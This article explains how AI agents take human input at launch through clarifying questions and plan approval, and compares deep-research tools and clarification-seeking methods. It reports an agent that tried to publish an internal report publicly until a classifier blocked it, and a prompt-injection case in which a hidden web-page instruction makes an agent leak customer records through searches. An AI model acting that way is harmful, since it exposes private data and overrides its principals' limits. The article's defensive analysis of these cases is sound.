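# Clarifying questions and plan approval before long autonomous agent runs

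## From one request to hours of unattended work

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can search the web, run code, edit files or send email, and it can take many such steps in a row without human intervention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's models, defines agents similarly. When the work took seconds, the question of when a person should have a say rarely came up. Now that it can take an hour or a whole night, many agents get most of their human input before they start. They ask a few questions or write a plan for someone to approve, then work alone.

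An *agent run* is the series of actions an agent takes after one human request, until it finishes or someone stops it. An *action* is one step of the run, usually a single tool call, such as a search, a file edit, or a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). *Input at launch* is everything the person tells the agent before it starts to act, including the request, any answers to questions, and any edits to a plan or approval of it.

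How much harm a misunderstanding at the start can do depends on what the agent can change. A *deep-research tool* searches and reads many sources and returns a written report, so a misunderstanding mostly wastes time and produces a report on the wrong thing. Coding agents and office agents change things such as source code, databases and the contents of other people's inboxes, so a misunderstanding can cause damage that remains after the run ends.

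### The order of events

For example, a manager might ask an office agent to compile the quarterly revenue report from the company databases and send it to the department heads.

For the agent, this is an *underspecified request*, one that lacks information the agent needs to do what the manager wants. A colleague of ten years would already know the missing details. "Quarter" may mean the fiscal quarter or the calendar quarter. If the company's fiscal year starts in February, the two first quarters share two months out of three, so a report on the wrong one would look plausible. The request also doesn't name a data source, and the company keeps revenue figures in more than one database. If the agent emails the wrong report, the manager can't take it back once ten department heads have read it, and can only send a second email with an apology.

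With human input at launch, the agent receives the request and then asks questions. It may list the databases and open last quarter's report, then ask the manager a *clarifying question* about something the request left open, such as whether to use the fiscal or calendar quarter. After that it writes a plan to query the billing database for the fiscal quarter, total the revenue by department, put the figures into last quarter's template and email the result to the department heads. Some products have a *plan mode* for this stage, in which the agent should investigate and write but change nothing until a person agrees. The manager reads the plan, may strike out a line, and approves it. The *approved plan* is the text as it stood at that moment. The agent then carries out the plan while the manager is in a meeting. When it finishes, the report is in ten inboxes and the agent has sent a message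 that the job is done.

In practice, some runs have no questions and no plan. Agents also stop partway through, although a question at that point only helps if somebody is there to answer it. Anthropic had its Claude model sort the reasons why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent). Clarifying a vague or incomplete request made up 13 percent, and asking for approval before an action 11 percent. Anthropic also found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

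People also tend to hand over the biggest piece of work first. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Among individual users, the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to call for work that would take an experienced person over an hour. Narrower refinements came later. So the agent tends to get its largest task when the user has told it the least.

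### Why approval of each action gave way

In the older arrangement, the agent proposes an action during the run and waits for a person to approve it. Claude Code long did this by default for every file write and shell command. Under such a rule, the manager would see a prompt just before the email was sent, which is a real advantage because sending it is the one step she cannot undo.

She would also have to stay at her computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as the drawback: a user who must approve every write and command cannot start a large task and walk away. Across some 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counted about ten actions per user prompt, and sometimes more than a hundred. If a hundred actions each wait five minutes for approval from a manager who is in and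 out of meetings, the waiting alone takes over eight hours.

Usage data loosely fit this. Among tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API, 87 percent on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that checking each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway.

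Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people who have seen many prompts keep clicking but stop looking closely at what they approve. Users approve 97 percent of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but that figure is weak evidence by itself because most prompts are for routine commands that should be approved. The same article reports a better test, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the real command in one prompt with a plainly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts.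 The overall rate may therefore not carry over to an engineer guarding a live database, but these caveats don't explain the drop as easily.

According to the same article, users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of prompts about single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. That may be right, but rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a better one, and a first draft of a plan gives people more to object to than a command to list some files.

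Experienced users had been moving away from step-by-step approval on their own. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let everything run without approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers, so many seem to have replaced approving each step with watching, which also requires someone to be present. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default *permission mode*, the setting that determines which actions run without a person's approval, for most individual and team subscribers. Under the new default, a *reviewing classifier*, a second model, allows or blocks actions in the person's place. Users who neither approve each step nor watch have their main chance to direct the work at launch.

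### How long the runs last

The most direct public measurements come from Claude Code. Anthropic timed each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something, or is interrupted by the user. A run that pauses for one question therefore counts as two turns, so turn length is a reasonable measure of how long the agent works without human input, though it doesn't show whether someone was watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

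It then fell somewhat. Anthropic guesses that this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases. Better models alone should have produced jumps, so Anthropic attributes part of the rise to users trusting the tool more and giving it more ambitious work.

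Later figures from 2026 are much larger, but they add up time across agents, so they don't show how long a single run lasts. Ten agents working six minutes each give the same total as one agent working an hour. Johnston and colleagues totalled the time that Codex agents worked for each OpenAI employee in a day. On 11 June the median was 2.5 hours and the 99th percentile was about 71 hours, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" for every human workday. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) puts interactive agent hours at six times employees' hours by August. The two companies are also not typical. In the week that Johnston and colleagues examined, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never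 ran two agents at the same time.

Some runs last many hours. Anthropic describes one customer, the self-driving company Nuro, whose research agents work overnight and hand in finished code changes by morning. How common this is is hard to judge, because the usage studies leave out much of this work. Anthropic's timings cover only interactive sessions, and the Codex totals exclude turns that run as part of a batch script. Anthropic's study of expertise also omits non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity according to the study. The published run lengths therefore probably understate the longest unattended work.

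Human reading time has not grown to match. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

### Task length and run length

People often mistake a model's "time horizon" for the length of its runs. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, publishes this figure for leading models. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not the time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete.

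Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR as finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours", but sixteen hours is how long the work would take a human expert. The same essay gives an example of how the model's working time can differ from a human's. An engineer pointed Claude at an upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and in about two hours it traced the fault to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days of work.

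OpenAI's figures on its own researchers need the same care, because the hours are again an estimate of human effort. According to OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour class involved at least one human intervention. But the finding shows that success on a big task often still depends on a person stepping in after launch.

A second reason to keep the time horizon separate from questions about launch is that METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check. METR says that agents did worse on messier work. The revenue request is messy because it doesn't specify the quarter, so a model's time horizon gives little guidance on what the agent will do with it.

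### Telling and limiting

Input at launch can tell the agent what the person wants and can also limit what the agent may do. People easily confuse the goal with the limits because they usually type both into the same text box.

An instruction can clarify the task, as in "Use the fiscal quarter," or limit what the agent may do, as in "Send nothing until I have seen the report." An agent that understands the report perfectly may still email a draft to the whole company, and an agent that cannot send email may still report on the wrong quarter, though without causing harm.

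An approved plan mixes information with limits on what the agent may do. From the line "query the billing database", the agent learns where the revenue figures are. The manager who approved the plan may well think it also puts the payroll database off limits, since none of the steps involve payroll. But a list of steps leaves it unclear whether unlisted actions are forbidden, so an agent that finds a gap in the billing data could interpret the plan either way.

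In the study of expertise, a classifier attributed each meaningful decision in the session transcripts to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. The percentages depend on a model's classification of the transcripts, and they measure who made each choice, not which options anyone had ruled out.

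In the revenue example, the manager would choose the quarter and the agent would choose the mailing list. If the list is out of date and includes someone who left for a competitor, the harm comes from an execution decision, and nobody can undo it once the email is sent. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls through its developer interface, Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent to be irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as its example. But the revenue task always ends with an email, so that average understates its risk.

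Anthropic describes an internal case similar to the invented one. An agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a narrow sense, this served the goal of making the report available. The agent knew what the user wanted, but it took a separate classifier reviewing its actions to keep the report inside the company. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user got a prompt asking what to do next.

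This kind of trouble tends to begin when conditions don't match the plan. Suppose the billing database is down when the agent reaches it. The agent could take the figures from the sales database, but that would be a *departure from the plan*, which is an action that the approved plan did not cover or ruled out, or a planned step left undone. A departure can also happen without an obstacle, for instance after *context compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a long run's record with a summary so that the model can continue. The alternative is *re-approval*, in which the agent asks the manager during the run to agree to the changed plan or new action. The run then has to wait until she is out of her meeting, a delay that getting her input at launch was supposed to prevent.

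## How deep-research tools ask about scope

A deep-research tool seldom needs re-approval because it mainly reads. Its mistakes are usually about scope, such as covering the wrong country or period or writing for the wrong reader. Developers therefore try to settle the scope before the search starts, through clarifying questions or a research plan that the user can edit. ChatGPT now offers both.

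### From request to research prompt

OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* describes three steps in ChatGPT's research process. First, an intermediate model (OpenAI gives GPT-4.1 as an example) asks the user about goals, preferences and limits. An intermediate model then turns the request and the answers into a more detailed prompt. Finally, the research model works from that prompt, searching and reading until it can write the report.

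A developer who calls the research model through OpenAI's API gets no clarifying questions or prompt rewriting. The model starts searching with whatever prompt it receives, so the prompt needs to be complete. Developers who want either step have to build it themselves, though OpenAI considers both optional when the prompt is already detailed enough.

OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* contains sample prompts for both steps. They may differ from the ones ChatGPT uses, but they show what OpenAI thinks a clarifying model should do. It should ask the three to six questions that would most reduce ambiguity, choosing ones whose answers would change the report's structure, depth or direction. If the user left out essentials such as time frame, budget or audience, it should ask about each explicitly, "even if it feels obvious or typical". It should assume no preferences, offer a few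 example answers, and sound like a conversation rather than a form.

The sample rewriting prompt tells the model to keep every detail the user gave, mark any essential details the user left out as open-ended, and invent nothing. The model should write in the first person, as if it were the user. It should also request things the user may not have mentioned, such as tables where they would help, suitable headings, and official websites over aggregators.

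OpenAI's worked example starts from the request "help me plan a trip to france". If the request is only rewritten, without clarifying questions, the research model gets a broad prompt meant to cover many possible trips. OpenAI warns that this often makes the result wordier, slower and more expensive. The example therefore adds clarifying questions before the research begins. The sample user answers that they are going to Paris and Nice with a friend for seven days in August, on a budget of under $1,500 without flights. Both travelers are in their mid-twenties and like history, French food and wine, and hiking.

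That reply settles a lot, but the $1,500 could be for one traveler or for both, and the difference may determine whether the report recommends hotels or hostel beds. The example has no second round of questions, so the rewriting model must either leave the budget ambiguous or guess.

### A clarifier that can search and ask again

NVIDIA's *Clarifier Agent* describes a design that does allow a second round of questions. The clarifier is the first stage of a deep-research agent that developers configure themselves. It starts with the conversation so far and short summaries of any documents the user uploaded, and it can call tools such as web search before deciding whether the request needs clarification. If so, it asks one question, then decides again after the user's reply is added to the conversation. Once it finds the request clear, it passes the full log of the exchange to the program that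 coordinates the research.

NVIDIA includes a clarifier because deep research takes a lot of time and computing power. It is less explicit about why the clarifier should ask only when a request is "genuinely ambiguous". By default, the clarifier can ask at most three times. NVIDIA's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)* shows developers how to lower the cap to one or switch the clarifier off. Once the cap is reached, the research starts even if the clarifier still classifies the request as unclear. The clarifier can search before asking only if a developer adds tools for it, since its tool list is empty by default.

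In NVIDIA's sample dialogue, the user asks about the economic effects of renewable energy in the G7 countries. The clarifier asks which countries to cover, and the user picks Germany and Japan, which changes nearly every search that follows. The clarifier then asks whether to cover GDP, jobs or both, and the user chooses both. A tool that had covered both without asking would probably have written much the same report.

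OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* also describes a system that asks clarifying questions only if the request lacks context. A triage agent checks for this. If context is missing, a clarifying agent asks two or three questions, and another agent writes the research instructions.

### Showing a plan

Google's Gemini instead shows the user a research plan. In *How Deep Research Works*, Sridhar and Selvan (2025) explain that people used to instant chat replies were new to runs of several minutes, so their team at Google used a card with a "Start research" button to show that something different was about to happen. Users could also change the direction first, much as they could if a good analyst explained an approach before getting to work. In their example, a venture capitalist asks about breakthroughs in small nuclear reactors and interesting companies in the supply chain, and can edit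 the plan before Gemini opens any websites.

A plan can expose errors that questions tend to miss, because a clarifying model can ask only about gaps it detects. If it has taken "small nuclear reactors" to mean research reactors at universities, it has no reason to ask what the investor meant. A plan full of university laboratories would show her the mistake if she read it.

The Gemini app shows a plan after every deep-research request, and the user can edit it or start the research, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. Popular Science's *How to use Google Deep Research to save hours of time* describes the editing as a chat in which each suggestion produces a revised plan. The report usually takes five to ten minutes, and the user can leave and wait for a notification. Google's instructions don't describe a way to redirect a run after it has started.

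Developers who use Gemini's research agent through Google's API get no plan unless they ask for one. Schmid (2026), in *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API*, lists plan review among the additions of April 2026, and Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* lists the setting as off by default. With the setting on, the agent returns a plan, and the developer's software can send corrections and get new versions. The developer approves the plan by sending the next message with the setting off or left out. Google's example message is "Plan looks good!", but the setting determines whether the research starts. If a developer sends a correction and forgets the setting, the agent treats this as approval and starts without showing a revised plan.

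In April 2025, *The UX of Deep Research* (Benson, 2025) found that ChatGPT usually asked its questions immediately and, in Benson's experience, never asked another during the run. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* reports that users often complained that they could not change a request once the tool had begun. OpenAI's release note of 10 February 2026, reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026), announced an editable plan, similar to Gemini's. It also announced that users could adjust direction mid-run, which goes beyond Gemini's design.

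OpenAI's current help article, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions, then proposes a plan for the user to review and modify. During the run, the user can interrupt to refine the focus or change which sources the tool may use. Users no longer have to wait for the finished report to correct the research, but they do have to be watching to see that it has gone wrong. The article doesn't mention a rewritten prompt, so it is unclear whether the plan has replaced that step or feeds into it.

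The plan guides the research more than it restricts it, so a user who approves one mostly fixes the topic. Sridhar and Selvan describe an agent that keeps planning as it reads. Asked how to get an athletic scholarship for shot put, it might find the qualifying information for Division I of American college sport, notice that Divisions II and III are still missing, and search for those next. Nobody could have written all those steps in advance, because each depends on the results of the one before.

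Source settings can restrict the run more firmly than the plan does. ChatGPT users can list particular websites and turn off the rest of the web, and Gemini users can deselect Google Search and leave only their own Drive or Gmail. A site list with the wider web turned off is meant to keep the research model from searching anywhere else, whatever the plan contains, while a line in the plan about favoring government statistics is only a preference.

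### Where the user's meaning gets lost

Generic questions are the mildest problem. OpenAI's sample prompt lists time frame, budget and audience as things to ask about, and these fit almost any request, so a model can ask about them without considering the topic much. One of OpenAI's examples is a request to research the economic impact of semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug, on health systems worldwide. Questions about the preferred length and the years to cover would be reasonable, but it would be more useful to ask whether "economic impact" means what health systems spend on the drug, what they save on hospital stays, or both. A report about only one of them could mislead a reader who needed to know the net effect.

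Some questions ask the user for facts that the tool could find. In OpenAI's sample code, the clarifying model has no search tool, so it can't check anything before asking. For the shot-put request, it might ask which division the student has in mind. According to the write-up of Sridhar and Selvan's talk, Division III schools offer no athletic scholarships, although other aid may be available. A student who doesn't know this could choose Division III, and the research would then focus on schools that don't offer the scholarship she wants. A model that searched first could instead ask whether she would consider other kinds of aid.

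The rewritten prompt causes a subtler problem, because the user may never see it. OpenAI says the process is "abstracted away" in ChatGPT. The research model gets a first-person text that mixes the user's requests with the rewriting model's additions, and the format doesn't require the additions to be marked. If the rewriter turns "recent" into "since 2023", the research model will treat 2023 as the user's own choice. The instruction to invent nothing should make such errors rarer. But the user, who could catch the error, sees only the report and can't tell from it that a study from 2022 is missing.

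OpenAI's sample code also shows how easily a developer can drop part of the conversation. In the France example, the code sends the rewriting model only the user's reply, without the original request or the clarifying questions. That reply makes sense on its own, but one such as "both, but mainly the second" would be unclear without the questions. NVIDIA's clarifier avoids this problem during clarification by keeping the questions and answers together in one log.

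In the *Deep Research Agents Cookbook*, a helper function stands in for the user and replies "No preference" to any question without a prepared answer. The sample run supplies no prepared answers, so every question would get that reply. This is demonstration code, but if a developer copied it into a product, users would never see the questions, and the tool would treat their missing answers as a lack of preference. A user who would have insisted on peer-reviewed sources would then get a search that treats all sources as acceptable.

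### Whether asking improves the report

The benefit of asking clarifying questions is hard to measure, since a question can take up the user's time and change nothing. *IDRBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive deep research, addresses this trade-off with a separate module that decides whether the agent should interrupt. The module's prompt tells the model to weigh a report that better matches the user's expectations against the burden on the user and the delay. The model can ask up to two questions, each about a single aspect of the research, and must avoid peripheral matters and technical details.

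The prompt also states that a well-targeted question often saves more effort than it takes. That is a plausible assumption, but it makes the agent more likely to ask. How often the agent interrupts therefore partly depends on the instructions, and the same model could behave quite differently in a product whose prompt encouraged questions less.

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) examined the questions that Alibaba's Qwen DeepResearch asks before it starts. Using both a language model and human evaluators as judges, the researchers found that better clarifying questions correlated with better final reports. They take this as a sign that the opening exchange shapes the rest of the run.

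Asking better questions may lead to better reports, but other explanations fit the correlation too. A model that knows a topic well will probably ask better questions about it and also write a better report, even if it ignores the answers. A clear request could also improve both. The correlation compares good questions with poor ones, so it doesn't show how the reports would have turned out with no questions. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the same requests with and without the exchange and have someone who knows what the user wanted judge both reports.

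### When a reading tool can do damage

Benson calls the deep-research process "side-effect free", meaning it changes no databases and sends no orders, so errors of scope usually do little harm. If one web page fails to load, others will do. To see how the tool would handle a hopeless task, he asked for a report on a random string of about fifty characters. The clarifying model could not make sense of the request, but he insisted. The research model then searched various sites, read about text encodings and ran code to try to decode the string. After 12 minutes it delivered a detailed report arguing that the string had no meaning.

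So the clarifying step didn't stop a pointless run, but the run wasted only time and computing. Google estimates that a typical task for its API agent takes about 80 searches and costs one to three dollars, and that most should finish within 20 minutes. It puts the more thorough version at three to seven dollars. Whether it's worth asking more questions to avoid wasting that much depends on how likely a misunderstanding is.

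The greater harm can come later, if somebody believes the report. OpenAI imagines the semaglutide report informing investment, insurers' strategy or public policy. If the research model took "global" to mean the countries with the best English-language data, the report would still have headings and figures, and its citations could all be accurate. An investor who checked the citations would miss the error, because it lies in the countries the report leaves out.

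An agent that can read private data can leak it through a web search, even without changing anything, because the search sends text out. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that assesses sales leads by reading customer records and then searching the web for each customer's company. An attacker sets up a page that ranks well in those searches and hides an instruction in its text to include the whole customer record in the next search. If the model follows the instruction, it sends the customer's name and email address outside the company as part of a web address.

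Approving the plan would offer little protection, because the plan would be to look up the lead and search for the company whether or not the run leaked data. Approving each lookup isn't possible either. Deep research in OpenAI's API can reach private data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. For other uses of the protocol, the API requires approval of every call by default. For deep research, developers have to turn approval off, because the tools only search and fetch and OpenAI considers human review less valuable there. That reasoning applies to damage to the records, but not to leaks, which can happen without write access.

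OpenAI's remedy is to split the work into phases. The agent first researches the public web without access to private data, then reads the private data in a second run without access to the web. This prevents it from leaking private data through web searches, the main route. A link or image address in the finished report can still leak data, so OpenAI also advises checking links before anyone opens them. Google likewise urges caution about combining sensitive internal files with web browsing.

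Giving tools write access removes the remaining protection. Deep research in ChatGPT can read from connected apps but, according to OpenAI, doesn't use their write actions. That boundary may be getting less clear, because in September 2026 OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced deep research inside Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office and everyday tasks. A later edition, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), omits the announcement, so it's uncertain whether the feature is still available in this form.

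ChatGPT Work can also act on websites where the user has signed in. One task OpenAI suggests is figuring out the utilities for a new apartment and signing up for the right plan. If the agent misunderstands something about the apartment, the result could be a contract rather than just a poor recommendation. OpenAI has the agent ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as payments, so the user is again approving a single action partway through the run.

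## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

Under the IDRBench prompt, a model must weigh a better report against the burden on the user, but the prompt gives no common scale for comparing them. Decision theory has had one since the early 1960s, called the *value of information*. An agent should ask a question if hearing the answer would improve its expected result, compared with its best action without the answer, by more than the burden of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to agents built on language models in *Value of Information*.

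### The rule and the revenue report

In symbols, the agent should ask question $q$ if

$$\sum_{y} p(y \mid q, b)\,\max_{a} EU(a \mid b_y)\;-\;\max_{a} EU(a \mid b)\;>\;c, \qquad EU(a \mid b)=\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

Here $\theta$ is one thing the user might have meant, and $b(\theta)$ is the probability the agent gives it. $U(\theta,a)$ measures how good the result is if the user meant $\theta$ and the agent takes action $a$. Averaging $U(\theta,a)$ over $b$ gives $EU(a \mid b)$, the expected utility of the action. In the first term, the agent considers each possible answer $y$, which it expects with probability $p(y \mid q,b)$, updates its probabilities to $b_y$, and picks the action that is then best. The second term is the highest expected utility it can get without asking, and $c$ is the utility lost by asking. If several questions pass the test, the agent asks the one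 with the largest surplus, then repeats the calculation using the answer.

Suppose the agent compiling the revenue report is 70 percent sure that "quarter" means the fiscal quarter, and that a wrong guess wastes 180 minutes of work. Guessing fiscal then loses 0.3 × 180 = 54 minutes on average. A correct answer from the manager removes that loss, so a question that takes 2 minutes is worth asking. If the agent is 99 percent sure, guessing loses only 1.8 minutes on average, so it should proceed without asking. The break-even point is high, about 98.9 percent, because the question takes much less time than a wrong guess wastes.

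If the manager is in a meeting for an hour and the agent has to wait for her, asking takes 62 minutes instead of 2. Assuming that a minute of delay is as bad as a minute of wasted work, an agent that is 70 percent sure should now guess. Delay often matters less than that, for instance if nobody needs the report until tomorrow or the agent has other work to do while it waits.

The email has the opposite effect. The 180-minute figure holds only if someone notices the mistake and has the report redone. If ten department heads receive the wrong figures and some of them plan budgets around them, the loss might be closer to 3,000 minutes. Even if the agent is 99 percent sure, guessing then loses 30 minutes on average, so the 2-minute question becomes worth asking. At 70 percent, the expected loss is 900 minutes, and the agent should wait for the meeting to end.

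Without an answer, the agent's best action may also be something safer than a guess. If the manager wanted the report only for herself, the agent could write both versions with, say, 20 extra minutes of work. The answer would then be worth 20 minutes rather than 54. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, the question is worth nothing.

### Estimating the probabilities and the stakes

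The calculation is easy once someone has supplied the 70 percent, the 180 minutes and the 2 minutes. Dong and colleagues get the probabilities from the language model. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and drafts a few questions, all yes/no or multiple choice so that it can go through every possible answer. For each possible answer, it predicts how likely that answer is, adds the question and answer to the conversation, and re-estimates the probability of each thing the user might want.

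They tested this on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, choosing flights and shopping online. Across different penalties for asking a question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold.

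Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it doesn't require tuning a threshold, but someone still has to specify the stakes and the penalty for asking a question. The researchers set these values themselves in the experiments, for example by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal. A manager who asks for a revenue report is unlikely to mention that a mistaken email would be as bad as losing 3,000 minutes, so an office agent would have to estimate that too.

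### Training a model to ask informative questions

Other methods leave out the stakes and measure only how much doubt a question removes. The usual measure is *expected information gain*:

$$I(G;A \mid Q,x)=H(G \mid x)-\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(G \mid x,Q,A)\big]$$

$G$ is the user's goal, $x$ the conversation so far, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the agent is certain and one bit when two possibilities are equally likely. The agent's 70/30 uncertainty about the quarter is 0.88 bits. If it also has no idea whether the manager prefers bar or line charts, that uncertainty is one bit, so an agent that chose questions by information gain alone would ask about the charts first.

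In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to ask questions on an agent's behalf. The agent handles retail and airline requests from a simulated customer. After the agent sees the result of each tool call, the clarifier can ask the customer a question or stay silent.

Calculating the expected gain over every possible goal and answer would take far too much computing, so the researchers trained the clarifier on an approximation. The clarifier first writes several candidate questions. A simulated customer answers each one, giving details only if the question is specific and relevant. Each exchange then earns a reward:

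$$R=\frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^{*} \mid x,Q,A)-\log P(G^{*} \mid x)\Big]$$

$G^{*}$ is a written statement of the customer's true goal, $L$ is its length in tokens (roughly, pieces of words), and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to that text. The reward is positive if the answer makes the goal easier to predict. Asking nothing gives a reward of zero, so a question that only clutters the conversation scores worse than no question. Training then makes questions that scored above their group's average more likely.

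Across five different agents, the trained clarifier raised the success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. It asked 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps in total, because good answers saved the agents some failed attempts. An untrained clarifier several times larger asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was slightly lower than with no questions. Another version was trained with rewards for questions that a separate language model judged to be good. It was tested with only one agent, and it worked as well as the first on retail tasks. On airline tasks, however, success fell from 14.3 percent without questions to 8 percent, so questions that look sensible can evidently still reduce success.

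The gains are modest, and most came from the 50 airline tasks, where the average improvement of 5.4 percentage points amounts to fewer than three tasks per agent. One of the weaker agents succeeded only 18 percent of the time even when Deng and colleagues gave it the customer's full intent from the start, so most of its failures had causes other than unclear intent. The design is also a poor fit for work like the revenue report, because the clarifier comes in only after the agent has used a tool, which is too late if the tool has sent an email.

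### Doubt about the request and doubt about the next step

An agent may be unsure because the request is vague or because the work is hard. Suppose a manager asks for a quarter's revenue. If the agent doubts that its database query adds up the revenue correctly, it should test the query, because the manager probably can't help. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish this doubt from uncertainty about which quarter she meant.

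*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a prompt, with no training, to separate uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the action. At every step, the model reasons about the situation and then rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) through 0.5 (it would be guessing at a preference) to 1 (critical details are missing). It then chooses an action and rates its confidence in that action. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or higher, the action must be a request for clarification. The ratings and the reasons for them stay in the record for later steps.

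To test this, Matsnev took online shopping tasks and simulated household chores and removed details from half of them, so that "put a mug in the cabinet" might become "put a mug somewhere". He scored the agents on *precision*, the share of the tasks they asked about that were missing details, and *recall*, the share of the tasks missing details that they asked about. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only when both are high. Averaged over five models, F1 on the chores rose from 0.39 with a single confidence score to 0.68, and F1 on the shopping tasks rose from 0.18 to 0.46.

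Those are large improvements, but an agent that asked every time would score about 0.67, because half the tasks were incomplete. The separate ratings therefore barely beat constant asking on the chores and did worse on the shopping tasks. The method looks better on the chores when measured by how often the decision to ask was right, at about 68 percent against 50 percent for constant asking. On the shopping tasks it was right slightly less than half the time. GPT-5.1 asked in only about a tenth of the incomplete shopping tasks, while GLM-4.7 asked in 83 percent.

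The extra ratings also seem to interfere with the task itself. Average success across all models and benchmarks fell from 28.6 to 27 percent. Matsnev found that when the new method failed and the simpler one succeeded, the agent often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do. In the household tasks, the model DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's success rate fell from 54 to 23 percent and its F1 from 0.77 to 0.72.

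Overconfidence is a more general problem. With every method Matsnev tested, the models' confidence in their actions was higher than their success rate. If their confidence in how they interpret a request is inflated in the same way, the value-of-information rule will lead them to skip questions they should ask. An agent that is 99 percent confident about the quarter, but right only 70 percent of the time in such cases, will skip a question worth 54 minutes because it estimates the value at 1.8 minutes.

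### Removing information from long tasks

Researchers can measure what an answer is worth more directly by removing information from a complete request and seeing how agents perform without it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that does this for tasks with dozens or hundreds of actions. A language model splits the request into pieces of information and rates how badly the task would fail without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. The pipeline then removes one or two pieces, and agents attempt the task several times from the shortened request.

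The missing information can be of four kinds:

- **Goal**: what to produce, or what counts as finished. The manager might not say what the revenue report should contain.
- **Constraint**: the rules, limits and methods. Which quarter to cover belongs here.
- **Input**: where the data is, such as which of the company's databases to use.
- **Context**: background that an insider would know, such as which people count as department heads.

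The outcomes of the attempts determine how serious the gap is. If every attempt fails, the gap is *outcome-critical*. If at least one succeeds but the attempts end differently, it is *divergent*, as might happen if some runs guessed the fiscal quarter and others the calendar quarter. If the agent reliably fills in the missing detail and succeeds, the gap is *benign*, and asking about it would waste time. The researchers also discard requests that have become different tasks. For example, a request for all users between 18 and 34 becomes a clear request for all users when its age limits are removed.

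The finished benchmark has 285 shortened requests taken from three existing benchmarks. Of these, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The researchers counted a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded, which is generous for work like sending an email, where the first attempt is the only one.

| Source of the tasks | Full request | Information removed | Removed, but agent can ask |
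|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using many connected tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

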